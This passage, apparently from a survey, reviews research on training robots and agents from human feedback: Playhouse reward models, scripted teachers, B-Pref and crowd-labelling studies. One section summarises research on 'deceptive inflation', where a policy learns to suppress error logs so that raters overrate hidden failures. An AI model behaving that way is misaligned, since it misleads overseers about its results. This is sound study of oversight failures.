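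If language models did drive the recent growth, research within reinforcement learning has shifted toward them, even though the field's share of all papers has stayed steady. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a third of the 2025 reinforcement learning papers were about language models. The other 800 or so would make up 4% of all papers, compared with 5.6% for all of reinforcement learning in 2017, when hardly any of it was about language models. There would still be almost six times as many of them as there were reinforcement learning papers in 2017.

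Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded experience without making new attempts, grew after 2022 but lost share. Its yearly paper count never rose above 1.6 times its 2022 level, while the total number of papers at the five conferences grew to almost 2.3 times its 2022 level. The topic's share was therefore at least 29% lower in 2025 than in 2022, even if its paper count peaked in 2025.

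The conference count best fits uneven growth in reinforcement learning as a whole, and it doesn't support the idea that language models reduced the number of papers in the field. It is much weaker evidence about research on human feedback, which could have shrunk or multiplied within the total of 1,202 papers. Even a falling count would not prove that researchers had moved to other topics. Showing that would require tracking what the same researchers worked on from year to year.

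### Language models at robotics conferences

None of the five conferences specialises in robotics. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made a broader count in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, covering 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024, including the robotics conferences ICRA, IROS and RSS. They used a small language model, rather than keyword matching, to identify papers about language models from their titles and abstracts. The number of these papers rose from 503 in 2019 to 2,027 in 2022 and 7,109 in 2024. By 2024, they made up over 60% of papers at language conferences and around 20% at machine-learning conferences, and their share at robotics conferences was rising too.

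Their figure for 2022 is about six times Khanbayov and Kurban's, partly because they covered many more conferences and partly because reading abstracts also finds papers that never use the expected keyword. The surge looks less abrupt in their count, since the number of papers had already quadrupled before ChatGPT appeared.

Some of the shift in attention to language models happened within robotics. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (2026) reviews 86 studies that built a language model into a system for human-robot interaction, most of them from 2024 and 2025. These studies do not show that RLHF spread to robots, because a robot can use a language model to hold a conversation without learning anything from human feedback.

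Robotics was also growing quickly in absolute terms. *Surviving the Paper Deluge* (Billard, Detry and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to robotics journals rose by 26% in 2023 and 31% in 2024. Reinforcement learning is well established in the field. *Human-Centered AI and Autonomy in Robotics* (Casini, Ducange and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,564 papers from 2000 to 2024 on artificial intelligence in autonomous robots and found a cluster of more than 500 on reinforcement learning, mainly for navigation and task management. That study did not separate human feedback from programmed rewards either.

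### Robots learn more from demonstrations than from judgements

Billard and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether researchers can still read everything in their own specialty. They chose learning from demonstration and searched IEEE Xplore, a large engineering database, for papers from 2024. The abstract had to contain "robot" and at least one of four terms: imitation learning, behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning (which infers a reward from demonstrations) or learning from demonstration. They read the 756 papers the search returned and judged 347 relevant. About two-thirds of those reported experiments on physical robots.

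The closest count for human feedback comes from Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They searched Scopus, another large database, for papers about robots that mentioned reinforcement or preference learning together with a phrase such as "human feedback", "user preference" or "human in the loop". They found 199 records from 2020 to 2025, or about 33 a year, compared with 756 on demonstrations in 2024.

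The counts come from different databases. Work on demonstrations also has settled names, while Coroiu and colleagues warn that research on human feedback for robots has no standard terminology yet and that their search probably missed some of it. Still, a gap of more than twenty to one is probably too large for search terms alone to explain. People often teach robots, but mostly by showing them what to do.

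Nearly 30% of the papers that Billard and colleagues surveyed combine learning from demonstrations with reinforcement learning, typically by inferring a reward or a description of the task from the demonstrations and then training a policy. These robots learn without a programmed reward, but also without human judgements of their behaviour. Plenty of research trains robots on human input, but a count limited to robots trained on human judgements would be small.

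Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) used broader criteria in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They surveyed 141 papers from 2008 to 2024 on people giving feedback to agents, including studies that never trained a reward model. Their search terms ranged from "human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning" to "agent machine teaching". The total averages about eight papers a year, but it is a minimum because they were collecting kinds of feedback, not measuring the field. They also note that training for language models relies mostly on comparisons between pairs of outputs, which they consider a very limited way for people to express themselves.

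### Twenty robotics studies out of 199

Coroiu and colleagues kept only 20 of their 199 records, but their criteria required much more than real participants, so the count doesn't show that nine out of ten studies use no real people. A study had to train a robot for a specific task, with real people taking part in the learning itself and giving the algorithm feedback. This excluded studies that relied entirely on simulated feedback. Each study's researchers also had to measure how the feedback affected the robot and how working with the robot affected the people.

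The last requirement excludes much ordinary RLHF research. A study in which 100 people compared recordings of a robot arm would not qualify if it reported only how well the arm performed. Christiano and colleagues' experiments would probably not have qualified either, even if they had used a physical robot and fallen within the years covered, because they measured the agents' scores and little about the contractors who gave the feedback.

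Coroiu and colleagues imposed this condition because people and robots adapt to each other. A worker who has learned to keep clear of a robot will judge its movements differently from someone who has just met it. Satisfaction was the most common measure of people's experience in the 20 studies, often alongside mental effort. Only one study measured trust and only one measured whether people felt safe, even though the robots share a workspace with them.

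Ten of the 20 studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, five were larger, and the review puts the other five in neither group. Even the larger studies did not recruit a representative sample of the people who would use the robots. On this evidence, the scarcity has not ended for research that studies the robot and its teacher together. The review gives no yearly trend, so it doesn't show whether researchers moved away from this work or it was always rare.

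### Who gave the feedback in 45 studies

In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) surveyed 45 studies from 2012 to 2024 to find out how often researchers test preference-learning methods on anyone but themselves. They did this before running an experiment with 16 people. The survey excluded work on language models, purely theoretical work and papers that had appeared only as preprints.

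Only 22 of the 45 studies had participants who were not also authors. Nine of those 22, a fifth of the whole sample, included non-experts. None described its participants' gender, ethnicity and education in enough detail to show whom the results apply to. The groups were also small, with a median of 19 participants in the 18 studies that gave a number.

The list also mistakenly includes one study twice, once with participants and once without, but this hardly affects the result. If the study is counted once, as having participants, then 22 of the 44 studies had them.

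Five of the nine entries on the list from before 2022 had outside participants, as did 17 of the 36 from 2022 to 2024. The number of studies with outside participants therefore more than tripled, while their share fell from 56% to 47%. With a sample this small, the fall in the share could easily be chance. The rise in numbers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Muslimani and Taylor found papers through Google and by following citations to two well-known works, one of them published only in 2021, and this method favours recent papers. Still, this is the best evidence among these counts that preference learning grew outside language models after 2022. It fits the description "grew unevenly" and is hard to reconcile with the idea that research simply moved to language models.

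The use of outside participants varied much more by place of publication than by year. Counting the duplicated study once, 14 of the 16 studies in robotics and human-robot interaction venues had outside participants, compared with 8 of the 28 published elsewhere, mostly at machine-learning and general AI conferences. This is probably because the robot in a machine-learning paper is usually simulated and comes with a programmed reward, so a scripted teacher can answer the questions in place of people.

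According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on human preferences still uses such a reward in place of real people, because of the cost. Muslimani and Taylor's list suggests that this is more common in work on simulated robots at machine-learning conferences than in work published in robotics venues. Khanbayov and Kurban's count of five conferences therefore leaves out the robotics venues, where real people were most likely to give the feedback.

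## Collecting judgements of behaviour that unfolds over time

Researchers must also decide what to ask the people they recruit. Asking them to compare two examples works well for chatbot replies or two-second clips of a running robot. It works much less well for an agent that spends five minutes in a house taking requests from someone, because there is no second recording of the same interaction going differently.

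### When two episodes have little in common

DeepMind had trouble comparing recordings of agents in its simulated house, the Playhouse, because people could ask the agents for whatever came to mind. One recording might show an agent building a tower of tissue rolls, and another an agent answering whether the bed is larger than the sofa. A rater could say which agent had done better, but the answer would tell us little about either task. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likens this to comparing apples with oranges.

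Researchers could restore the starting scene and have a person attempt the same interaction with each agent, but long interactions diverge, as two runs of a coding agent do. If the first agent drops a cup, the person will probably ask it to pick the cup up. The second recording won't include that request, so the two agents will have been given different instructions.

The DeepMind team therefore compared moments within a single recording. The room, the person and the request are the same for both moments, so the rater only has to notice whether things got better or worse.

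### Five million marks

Each episode had two players, a setter who gave instructions or asked questions and a solver who followed the instructions or answered the questions. The agent first learned the solver's role by behavioural cloning from recordings of two people playing together. People then played as setters with this agent. In some episodes, a second person watched and took over when the agent was failing.

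Raters later watched the recordings from the solver's point of view and read the dialogue. They could move back and forth in time and click on any moment of progress or regress. When the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, progress included picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck. Picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking things over counted as regress. For spoken answers, raters marked each utterance as right or wrong, and they marked relevant clarifying questions as positive.

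The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. That is roughly 30,000 hours of recordings.

To turn marks into a reward model, the team adapted the Bradley–Terry formula, which normally compares two separate segments. A network predicts a utility *U* for everything that has happened in the episode up to a given moment. For two moments *t₁* and *t₂*, with *t₂* the later one, the loss of this inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model is

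$$
\text{loss} =
\begin{cases}
-\log \sigma\big(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1}\big) & \text{if all marks in between are positive}\\
-\log \sigma\big(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2}\big) & \text{if all marks in between are negative}\\
C\,\big(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1}\big)^2 & \text{if there are no marks in between}
\end{cases}
$$

A positive mark between two moments thus counts as a preference for the later moment, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. The third case keeps the utility roughly level while the rater marks nothing, and the constant *C* sets how strongly it does so. Training skips pairs of moments that have both kinds of mark between them, since the marks do not show whether the gains outweighed the losses.

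A network trained this way could still learn that picking things up is good whatever the person asked for, so the team also trained it on artificial failures. In a third of the episodes, they replaced the instruction with one from another episode or swapped in an unrelated answer, and treated the result as bad behaviour. They also tried a simpler reward model, which predicted at each step whether a rater would leave a mark. Agents trained on it did better than behavioural cloning but significantly worse than agents trained on the comparisons between moments.

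### Rewards from changes in utility

The agent's reward at each step is the change in predicted utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Suppose the cup robot picks up the cup and then drops it, and the network assigns these utilities:

| Moment | Utility | Reward since the previous moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner has made the request | 0.5 | – |
| The robot is holding the cup | 1.7 | +1.2 |
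| The cup is on the floor | 0.9 | −0.8 |

If the rater gave the grasp a positive mark and the drop a negative one, the losses for the two steps are −ln σ(1.2), or 0.26, and −ln σ(0.8), or 0.37. Training ignores the pair made up of the first and last moments, because both kinds of mark lie between them. The two rewards add up to 0.4, which is the final utility minus the first, 0.9 − 0.5. The same holds for an episode of any length, since every utility in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

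$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = U(x_T) - U(x_0)$$

The difference rule removes one common fault of programmed rewards. Popov and colleagues' simulated arm held on to its brick because holding it brought a reward at every step. Under this rule, an agent is rewarded once for a grasp, when the utility rises, and not for holding on. Repeatedly picking up a cup and putting it back also yields no reward in total, provided the utility returns to its old value each time.

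The utility may not return to its old value, because the network scores the whole history of the episode, not just the current scene. If the network has learned that every grasp earns a positive mark, its estimate could rise with each repeated grasp. The rule also does not protect against a network that overrates the final outcome.

Discounting also weakens the guarantee. The team used a discount factor of 0.96 per step, so a loss 50 steps away counts for 13% as much as an immediate one. An agent that gains 1.2 now and loses it 50 steps later still comes out about 1.04 ahead in the total the algorithm maximises.

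### How the Playhouse agents did

Reinforcement learning takes far more practice than people could supply live, so the team used recordings of the setters. The simulator recreated the opening scene of a recorded episode and replayed the setter's words and movements at their original times, while the agent acted freely. The agent also continued to learn by imitating human recordings throughout this stage.

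People then played live five-minute sessions with the trained agent, giving it 3.5 instructions on average. They judged 89% of the interactions successful. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that this was 93% of the rate people achieved as solvers (the paper also gives 92%), which would put the human success rate at about 96%. The agent trained only by behavioural cloning did significantly worse and took longer.

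Live sessions are a poor way to compare many versions of an agent, since every setter asks for different things. The team instead used the Standardised Test Suite, a method from its earlier work. They drew 162 scenarios at random from episodes in which setters had been told to challenge the agent, with requests such as putting the circular objects into a green bin. Each agent continued every scenario ten times, and people scored each continuation as a success or a failure. The agent trained on human feedback again beat the cloned one, and it also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters.

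The team also used the suite to test programmed rewards directly. They had written code that generated instructions and detected success for six simple tasks, such as lifting a named object, counting objects or putting one object next to another. Agents trained on these rewards did well on the six tasks but poorly on the test suite, where the requests came from people. The agent trained on human marks never received the programmed rewards, yet it succeeded about twice as often as the cloned agent at putting one object next to another.

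This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the agents trained on programmed rewards also practised on a much narrower set of instructions. The two differences are hard to separate in practice, since researchers can use a programmed reward only for requests that somebody has written code for.

The team also tried repeating the cycle on a single task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, trained a reward model and a new agent, and collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent. Each round produced a better agent, and the second-round agent scored higher than people did. Two rounds on one task do not show how long such gains would continue, or whether they extend to tasks such as answering questions, where feedback had helped less than with movement.

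Raters notice immediate progress most easily, and every mark counts equally in training. An agent may therefore avoid a step that raters usually mark as a setback, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. If a pile of books covers the table, the cup robot has to move the books first, and a rater may see only a robot handling the wrong objects. Asking raters to judge longer stretches would help, but each recording would then yield fewer judgements.

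A different drawback of replaying the setter is that the recorded person cannot answer clarifying questions, so the agent cannot learn that asking them is useful. The team tried replacing the recordings with a second agent that imitated setters. Solvers trained this way did as well as the others in live sessions and on an easier set of scenarios, but worse on the 162 hard ones.

As in Pong, the reward model is reliable only on behaviour similar to what raters have seen, so the team has to collect marks on new five-minute recordings as the policy changes.

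### What raters cannot see

A rater can also misjudge behaviour because the recording leaves out information, as happened with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. OpenAI could fix this with depth cues only because somebody noticed the error and knew what information was missing.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in general when raters see only part of what happens. Their rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what really took place, and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected return under that belief. If *τ* is the true trajectory, *O(τ)* what the rater sees of it, *B* the rater's belief and *G* the true return, then a standard reward model learns

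$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid O(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau')$$

This is how good the behaviour looks, and reinforcement learning then maximises it in place of *G*.

One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics software on a computer. The rater sees only the log, where a failed installation leaves an error message unless the agent suppresses it. An empty log could therefore mean a hidden failure or no attempt at all. Suppose, for illustration, that a visible failure is worth −4, a hidden one −5 and no attempt 0. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% values an empty log at −0.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 97% of the time, although the hidden failure is worse. Only a rater who puts the chance above 80% would usually prefer the visible failure.

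Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better than the truly best one because it makes the rater overestimate its results by more. A policy counts as deceptive if it produces false beliefs that raise its score; the term doesn't require intent. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real performance to keep the rater from underestimating it. In their second example, a successful installation normally prints no message. A suspicious rater assumes that nothing happened, so the agent learns to print a long report that people don't want.

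They proved that when such training goes wrong, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the observations involve no randomness, that the learned policy is optimal for *G_obs* but not for *G*, and that the policy it is compared with is optimal for *G* but not for *G_obs*. The result also covers Direct Preference Optimization. It describes the ideal outcome with unlimited comparisons, so it does not show how often these faults arise in practice.

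If researchers know what the rater believes, they can build that belief into the reward model. Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulations with a synthetic rater. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while the corrected version found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Even exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs can leave the goal ambiguous. For instance, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparisons based on the log can't show how much the rater minds the suppression.

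*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a person's beliefs about only the features that matter to them, such as whether the cup is intact, because describing their beliefs about every detail of a kitchen would be infeasible. It also separates failing to see something from failing to understand it, since a rater with a complete recording may still be unable to work out what it shows. Better cameras would help only with failing to see. The theory has been developed mostly with software in mind, but a household robot can act out of its owner's sight as easily as a software agent can run a command its user doesn't see.

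### Who decides when to give feedback

DeepMind's raters chose which moments to mark. A system can instead prompt raters at fixed points, which produces more answers but may miss important moments. Coroiu and colleagues compared the two approaches in a virtual reality experiment, published alongside their review of robotics studies.

Participants stood at a workstation in a virtual workshop and sorted objects by colour while a humanoid robot brought and removed crates. Two other robots crossed its path. From time to time, participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or down. Twenty-three of them could open the question whenever they liked, while for the other 21 it appeared at every third crate delivered to the conveyor belt. Afterwards, all participants filled in questionnaires about how safe they had felt and how demanding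 the work had been.

| | Participants started the feedback | System requested the feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of answers | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Positive answers | 78% | 93% |
| Match with how safe people had felt | Better | Worse |

The extra requests did not detectably increase mental effort. But unprompted answers matched people's later reports of feeling safe or unsafe much more closely than prompted answers did (estimated model difference 1.0, 95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). Unprompted answers may also have tracked how close the robot came to hitting the participant, though the credible interval for this effect narrowly included zero. People seem to have noticed the uncomfortable moments, but given a thumbs up when asked later, while the robot was behaving well.

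The design may have exaggerated the difference. The system asked for feedback just after a successful delivery, which probably encouraged positive answers. The robots also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so participants could reasonably say that the distance had always been "sufficient". All the participants came from the institute that ran the study. Coroiu and colleagues also excluded four other people who gave no feedback, and silence is harder to interpret when people can choose whether to answer. Most importantly, they did not train a robot on the answers, so the experiment shows that unprompted feedback can carry more information per answer, but not that it produces a better policy.

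### Reasons and brain signals

A preference does not show what the person was reacting to. A rater may like a route because it is short or because it keeps clear of a rock, and a reward model may learn the wrong reason. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road driving, in which people also ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, which is easy to arrange when the scene involves no people. They trained the network to predict both the choice and the reasons.

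They also tested regularisation, which penalises rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one step to the next. The learned reward only supplemented a programmed one, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators then compared the resulting behaviour without knowing which policy had produced it.

| What the reward model learned from | Success (weight 0.1) | Success (weight 0.2) | Preferred by annotators (0.1) | Preferred by annotators (0.2) |
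| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding raters' reasons clearly helped a reward model that otherwise learned only from their choices. But regularisation alone helped at least as much and required no extra work from raters. The reasons may have worked partly by making the learned reward more stable.

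Other researchers want feedback that people do not have to give deliberately. When people see a machine make a mistake, an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, often shows a characteristic response. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a network to estimate the probability *p* of this response and used 1 − *p* as part of the reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move a can past several obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 54% with a detailed programmed reward and 0% with a reward that covered only success and collisions.

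The EEG signals came from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier study. None of them saw the simulated arm, so the signals cannot contain their opinion of its movements. The experiment still suggests that an error detector with roughly 70% to 90% accuracy is good enough to learn from.

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, came closer to real feedback by using brain recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered the same kind of simulated robot that the researchers later trained. The recordings came from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track changes in blood flow in the brain. Adding the decoded signal to the robot's estimates of each action's value clearly improved learning, while adding it to the reward had little or no effect. The improvement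 shrank when the researchers corrupted the signal. TAMER had also treated feedback as a judgement of an action's value, but for a different reason.

But the decoder had learned to predict whether an action was close to what a nearly optimal policy would do, not whether the participant approved of it. On a task with no known optimal policy, researchers would have to ask people for their judgements before they could train the decoder.

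### Judging imagined behaviour

All these methods need a recording of the behaviour, so a person can judge a crash only after the agent has crashed. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on ReQueST, an earlier method that avoids this problem by showing people imagined behaviour. ReQueST first trains a world model, a network that predicts what happens after each action, on old recordings that contain no rewards. It then searches for the imagined trajectories whose labels would be most informative, asks a person to label them, retrains the reward model and searches again.

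ReQueST's search for trajectories is slow. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing game, generating one 50-step trajectory took over three minutes, and the best ReQueST model needed 75, so the person would have spent about four hours waiting. Kazantzidis and colleagues propose their own method, DROPJ, in which the person drives inside the world model for five minutes, deliberately including some bad driving, and then compares pairs of clips from those drives. These clips were more varied than ReQueST's, probably because a person knows which situations matter.

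DROPJ also has the person judge whether each clip is safe, and in effect it weakens every preference that is not about safety. If only one clip is safe, the system records a preference for it with full confidence, a label of 1. If both are safe, the person picks the better one and the system records a label of 0.75. With a label of 0.75, the usual cross-entropy loss is lowest when the two predicted returns differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas with a label of 1 it keeps falling as the difference grows.

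To drive, the system imagines many possible sequences of actions, scores them with the reward model, carries out the start of the best one, then plans again. It never drove onto the grass during training because it trained entirely in imagination, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. After 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, DROPJ's car left the road significantly less often than cars trained on plain preferences, though it covered less of the track because it slowed down for bends.

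One person supplied most of the feedback. A second person then repeated all the DROPJ comparisons, and the car trained on those answers drove about as well and stayed off the grass. When both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs that involved danger and 23% of the others. The method still worked with random answers to 60% of the harmless pairs, but failed when more than about 15% of the answers about dangerous pairs were wrong.

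Imagined clips can also mislead people. Both raters skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the world model had produced impossible images. The old recordings have to include some failures, or the world model cannot show what failure looks like. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest staging mild ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier. Their "real world" was a game with a programmed score, which they hid during training and used to measure the results. The car coped when they changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both, most likely because the reward model had learned to reward staying on grey and avoiding green.

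## Simulated teachers in place of people

In Kazantzidis and colleagues' driving game, a person took 66 minutes to make 500 comparisons. A scripted teacher can make that many almost instantly, so researchers often use one in place of people.

### How a scripted teacher works

Scripted teachers need a task that already has a programmed reward, such as the walking and running tasks in standard simulators. The researchers hide this reward from the agent. When the algorithm asks about two segments, the program adds up the hidden reward *r* over each and prefers the larger total:

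$$\mu = \begin{cases} (1, 0) & \text{if } \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\\ (0, 1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If two clips of a walking robot score 31.0 and 30.9, the program always picks the first, just as it would if the second had scored 3. After training, the researchers use the hidden reward again to measure how well the policy performs.

Using a scripted teacher is circular, because preference learning is meant for tasks without a reward function and a scripted teacher needs one. Anyone who has that function could train the agent on it directly. To build a scripted teacher for the cup robot, someone would first have to write the missing reward function. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *PrefCLM* that scripted teachers bring back the reward engineering that preference learning was supposed to avoid. They add that a fixed script is a poor model of people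 working with a robot, whose feedback varies from person to person and changes over time.

Researchers defend simulated teachers mostly on practical grounds. Reinforcement learning results vary between runs, so researchers average several. Ten runs with 1,000 answers each would take a person 8 to 14 hours, at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed. That is for one method on one task, and testing another method requires new answers because its agent produces different clips. A script also gives every method the same teacher, and researchers can use the hidden reward to score the results. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, accept these arguments and want scripted feedback to be a core part of testing, but not all of it.

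The circularity does little harm when researchers compare how many answers different algorithms need to recover a known goal, but it matters a great deal when they study whether people can teach a robot what they want.

### PEBBLE

Many later methods build on *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), an algorithm designed to need fewer answers. It changes Christiano and colleagues' process in two ways.

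The agent first explores without any feedback. It is rewarded for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The reward is the logarithm of the distance to the *k*-th nearest earlier state. An untrained agent mostly twitches at random, which gives a teacher little to judge, but after this exploration the teacher has clips of varied movements.

PEBBLE also keeps all the agent's past experience and learns from it repeatedly, while Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour. The rewards stored with that experience become outdated when the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each update.

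On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE did as well with 1,400 scripted answers as the same learning algorithm did when trained on the true reward. The researchers then acted as teachers themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught the hopping leg a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900.

The programmed reward for walking in a standard benchmark also had a fault. An agent trained on it earned the maximum score while using only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, an agent walked on both legs. A scripted teacher could not have made this correction, because it bases its answers on the programmed reward, which already gave the one-legged walk the maximum score.

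### B-Pref and its imperfect teachers

PEBBLE's scripted teacher never made a mistake. Later in 2021, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues) introduced a benchmark with less reliable teachers. It has six scripted teachers and four tasks. Two tasks involve walking, and in the other two a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole.

| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
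| Oracle | Always prefers the higher total | β → ∞ |
| Stoc | Chooses at random, with better odds for the higher total | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both totals are too low | δ_skip > 0 |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close | δ_equal > 0 |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | γ = 0.9 |

The random and short-sighted teachers use the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward in it and two added constants:

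$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\right)}$$

*H* is the length of the clip, and β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. With β and γ both at 1, this is the original formula, so totals of 3 and 2 again give a 73% chance of picking the better clip. Raising β to 5 makes the chance 99.3%, and with β = 0 the teacher chooses at random. The error rate also depends on the units of the reward. With β = 1 and totals of 30 and 20, the teacher almost always picks the better clip, so the same setting can produce frequent errors on one task and very few on another.

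The constant γ makes earlier steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end of the clip has 35% of the weight of one at the end.

The teacher calls two clips equal when their scores differ by less than a threshold, which rises as the agent improves. *RIME* (2024), a later method tested on these teachers, sets the threshold to 10% of the agent's average return, scaled down to the length of a clip. If the agent averages 400 points over 1,000 steps, two 50-step clips count as equal when they differ by less than 2 points.

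Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both learned fairly efficiently when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with the teachers that could be wrong. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, teachers that declared ties or skipped questions were more useful than the oracle. Forcing a choice between two equally bad clips may teach the reward model a difference that does not matter.

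A 10% error rate is twice the rate implied by Christiano and colleagues' model. They assumed that 10% of answers are random, and half of those would be right by luck, leaving 5% wrong. The benchmark gives each teacher only one fault, while a person can be short-sighted, careless and undecided in the same session.

### What changed when people answered

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared the oracle with 2,033 crowd workers from 46 countries. A simulated two-legged robot had to learn to stand, walk or run. Each task had ten rounds of questions. Fifty people judged every pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Feedback ended after 190,000 training steps, and the policies then trained for another 310,000 steps on the finished reward models.

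| Average return, where 1 equals training on the true reward | Stand | Walk | Run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, up to step 190,000 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Script, up to step 190,000 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| People, after step 190,000 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Script, after step 190,000 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human and scripted teachers were almost equally good until the last round, when the scripted teacher did better, especially on standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the goal.

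Another possible explanation is that people shared a standard that differs from the programmed reward. Agreement between people rose during training, from about 0.1 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It should have fallen if the late comparisons had simply been too hard. The researchers scored every policy with the programmed reward, which favours the simulated teacher because its answers come from that reward. Still, some of the gap was probably real error, since the walker that people trained sometimes had both feet off the ground, which makes its gait a run.

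People did better than the script at the start of training. When both judged the same clips of an untrained robot, one round of human answers produced better policies on all three tasks (for example, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking). The majority human answer matched the script's on only 58% to 75% of pairs. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage to ties, which people often called and the script never did. This explanation fits the success of B-Pref's teacher that could call ties.

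They also tried training on only the 100 pairs that people agreed on most. For standing and walking, this worked worse than training on 100 random pairs, perhaps because discarding disputed labels also discards the ties. Discarding disputed labels is therefore not a safe way to clean human data.

The crowd experiment used a single algorithm, so it cannot show whether scripted teachers rank algorithms correctly. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) compared several. Its method, DPPO, uses no reward model and moves the policy towards the actions in preferred clips. The other methods combined a reward model called Preference Transformer with either IQL or CQL, two algorithms that learn from fixed recordings.

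With human labels on six running and hopping datasets, DPPO averaged 78.8 points, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2. With scripted labels, DPPO still scored highest and the IQL version did about as well as before, but the CQL version's score fell sharply. Testing only with scripted labels would have identified the best method but underrated the CQL version. An and colleagues conclude that human and scripted preferences are not interchangeable.

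Muslimani and Taylor's method, SDP, collects 50,000 steps of random behaviour, labels them all with the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model on them before the teacher gives any feedback. With scripted teachers, SDP significantly improved performance in 23 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and significantly reduced it in none.

The researchers then recruited 16 people to teach a simulated pendulum or cart to swing a pole upright, using 40 or 48 comparisons. SDP kept a significant advantage over PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final performance or speed of learning. On the cart task, it worked about equally well with people and scripted teachers. But the researchers had chosen easy tasks to save the participants' time, and 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI.

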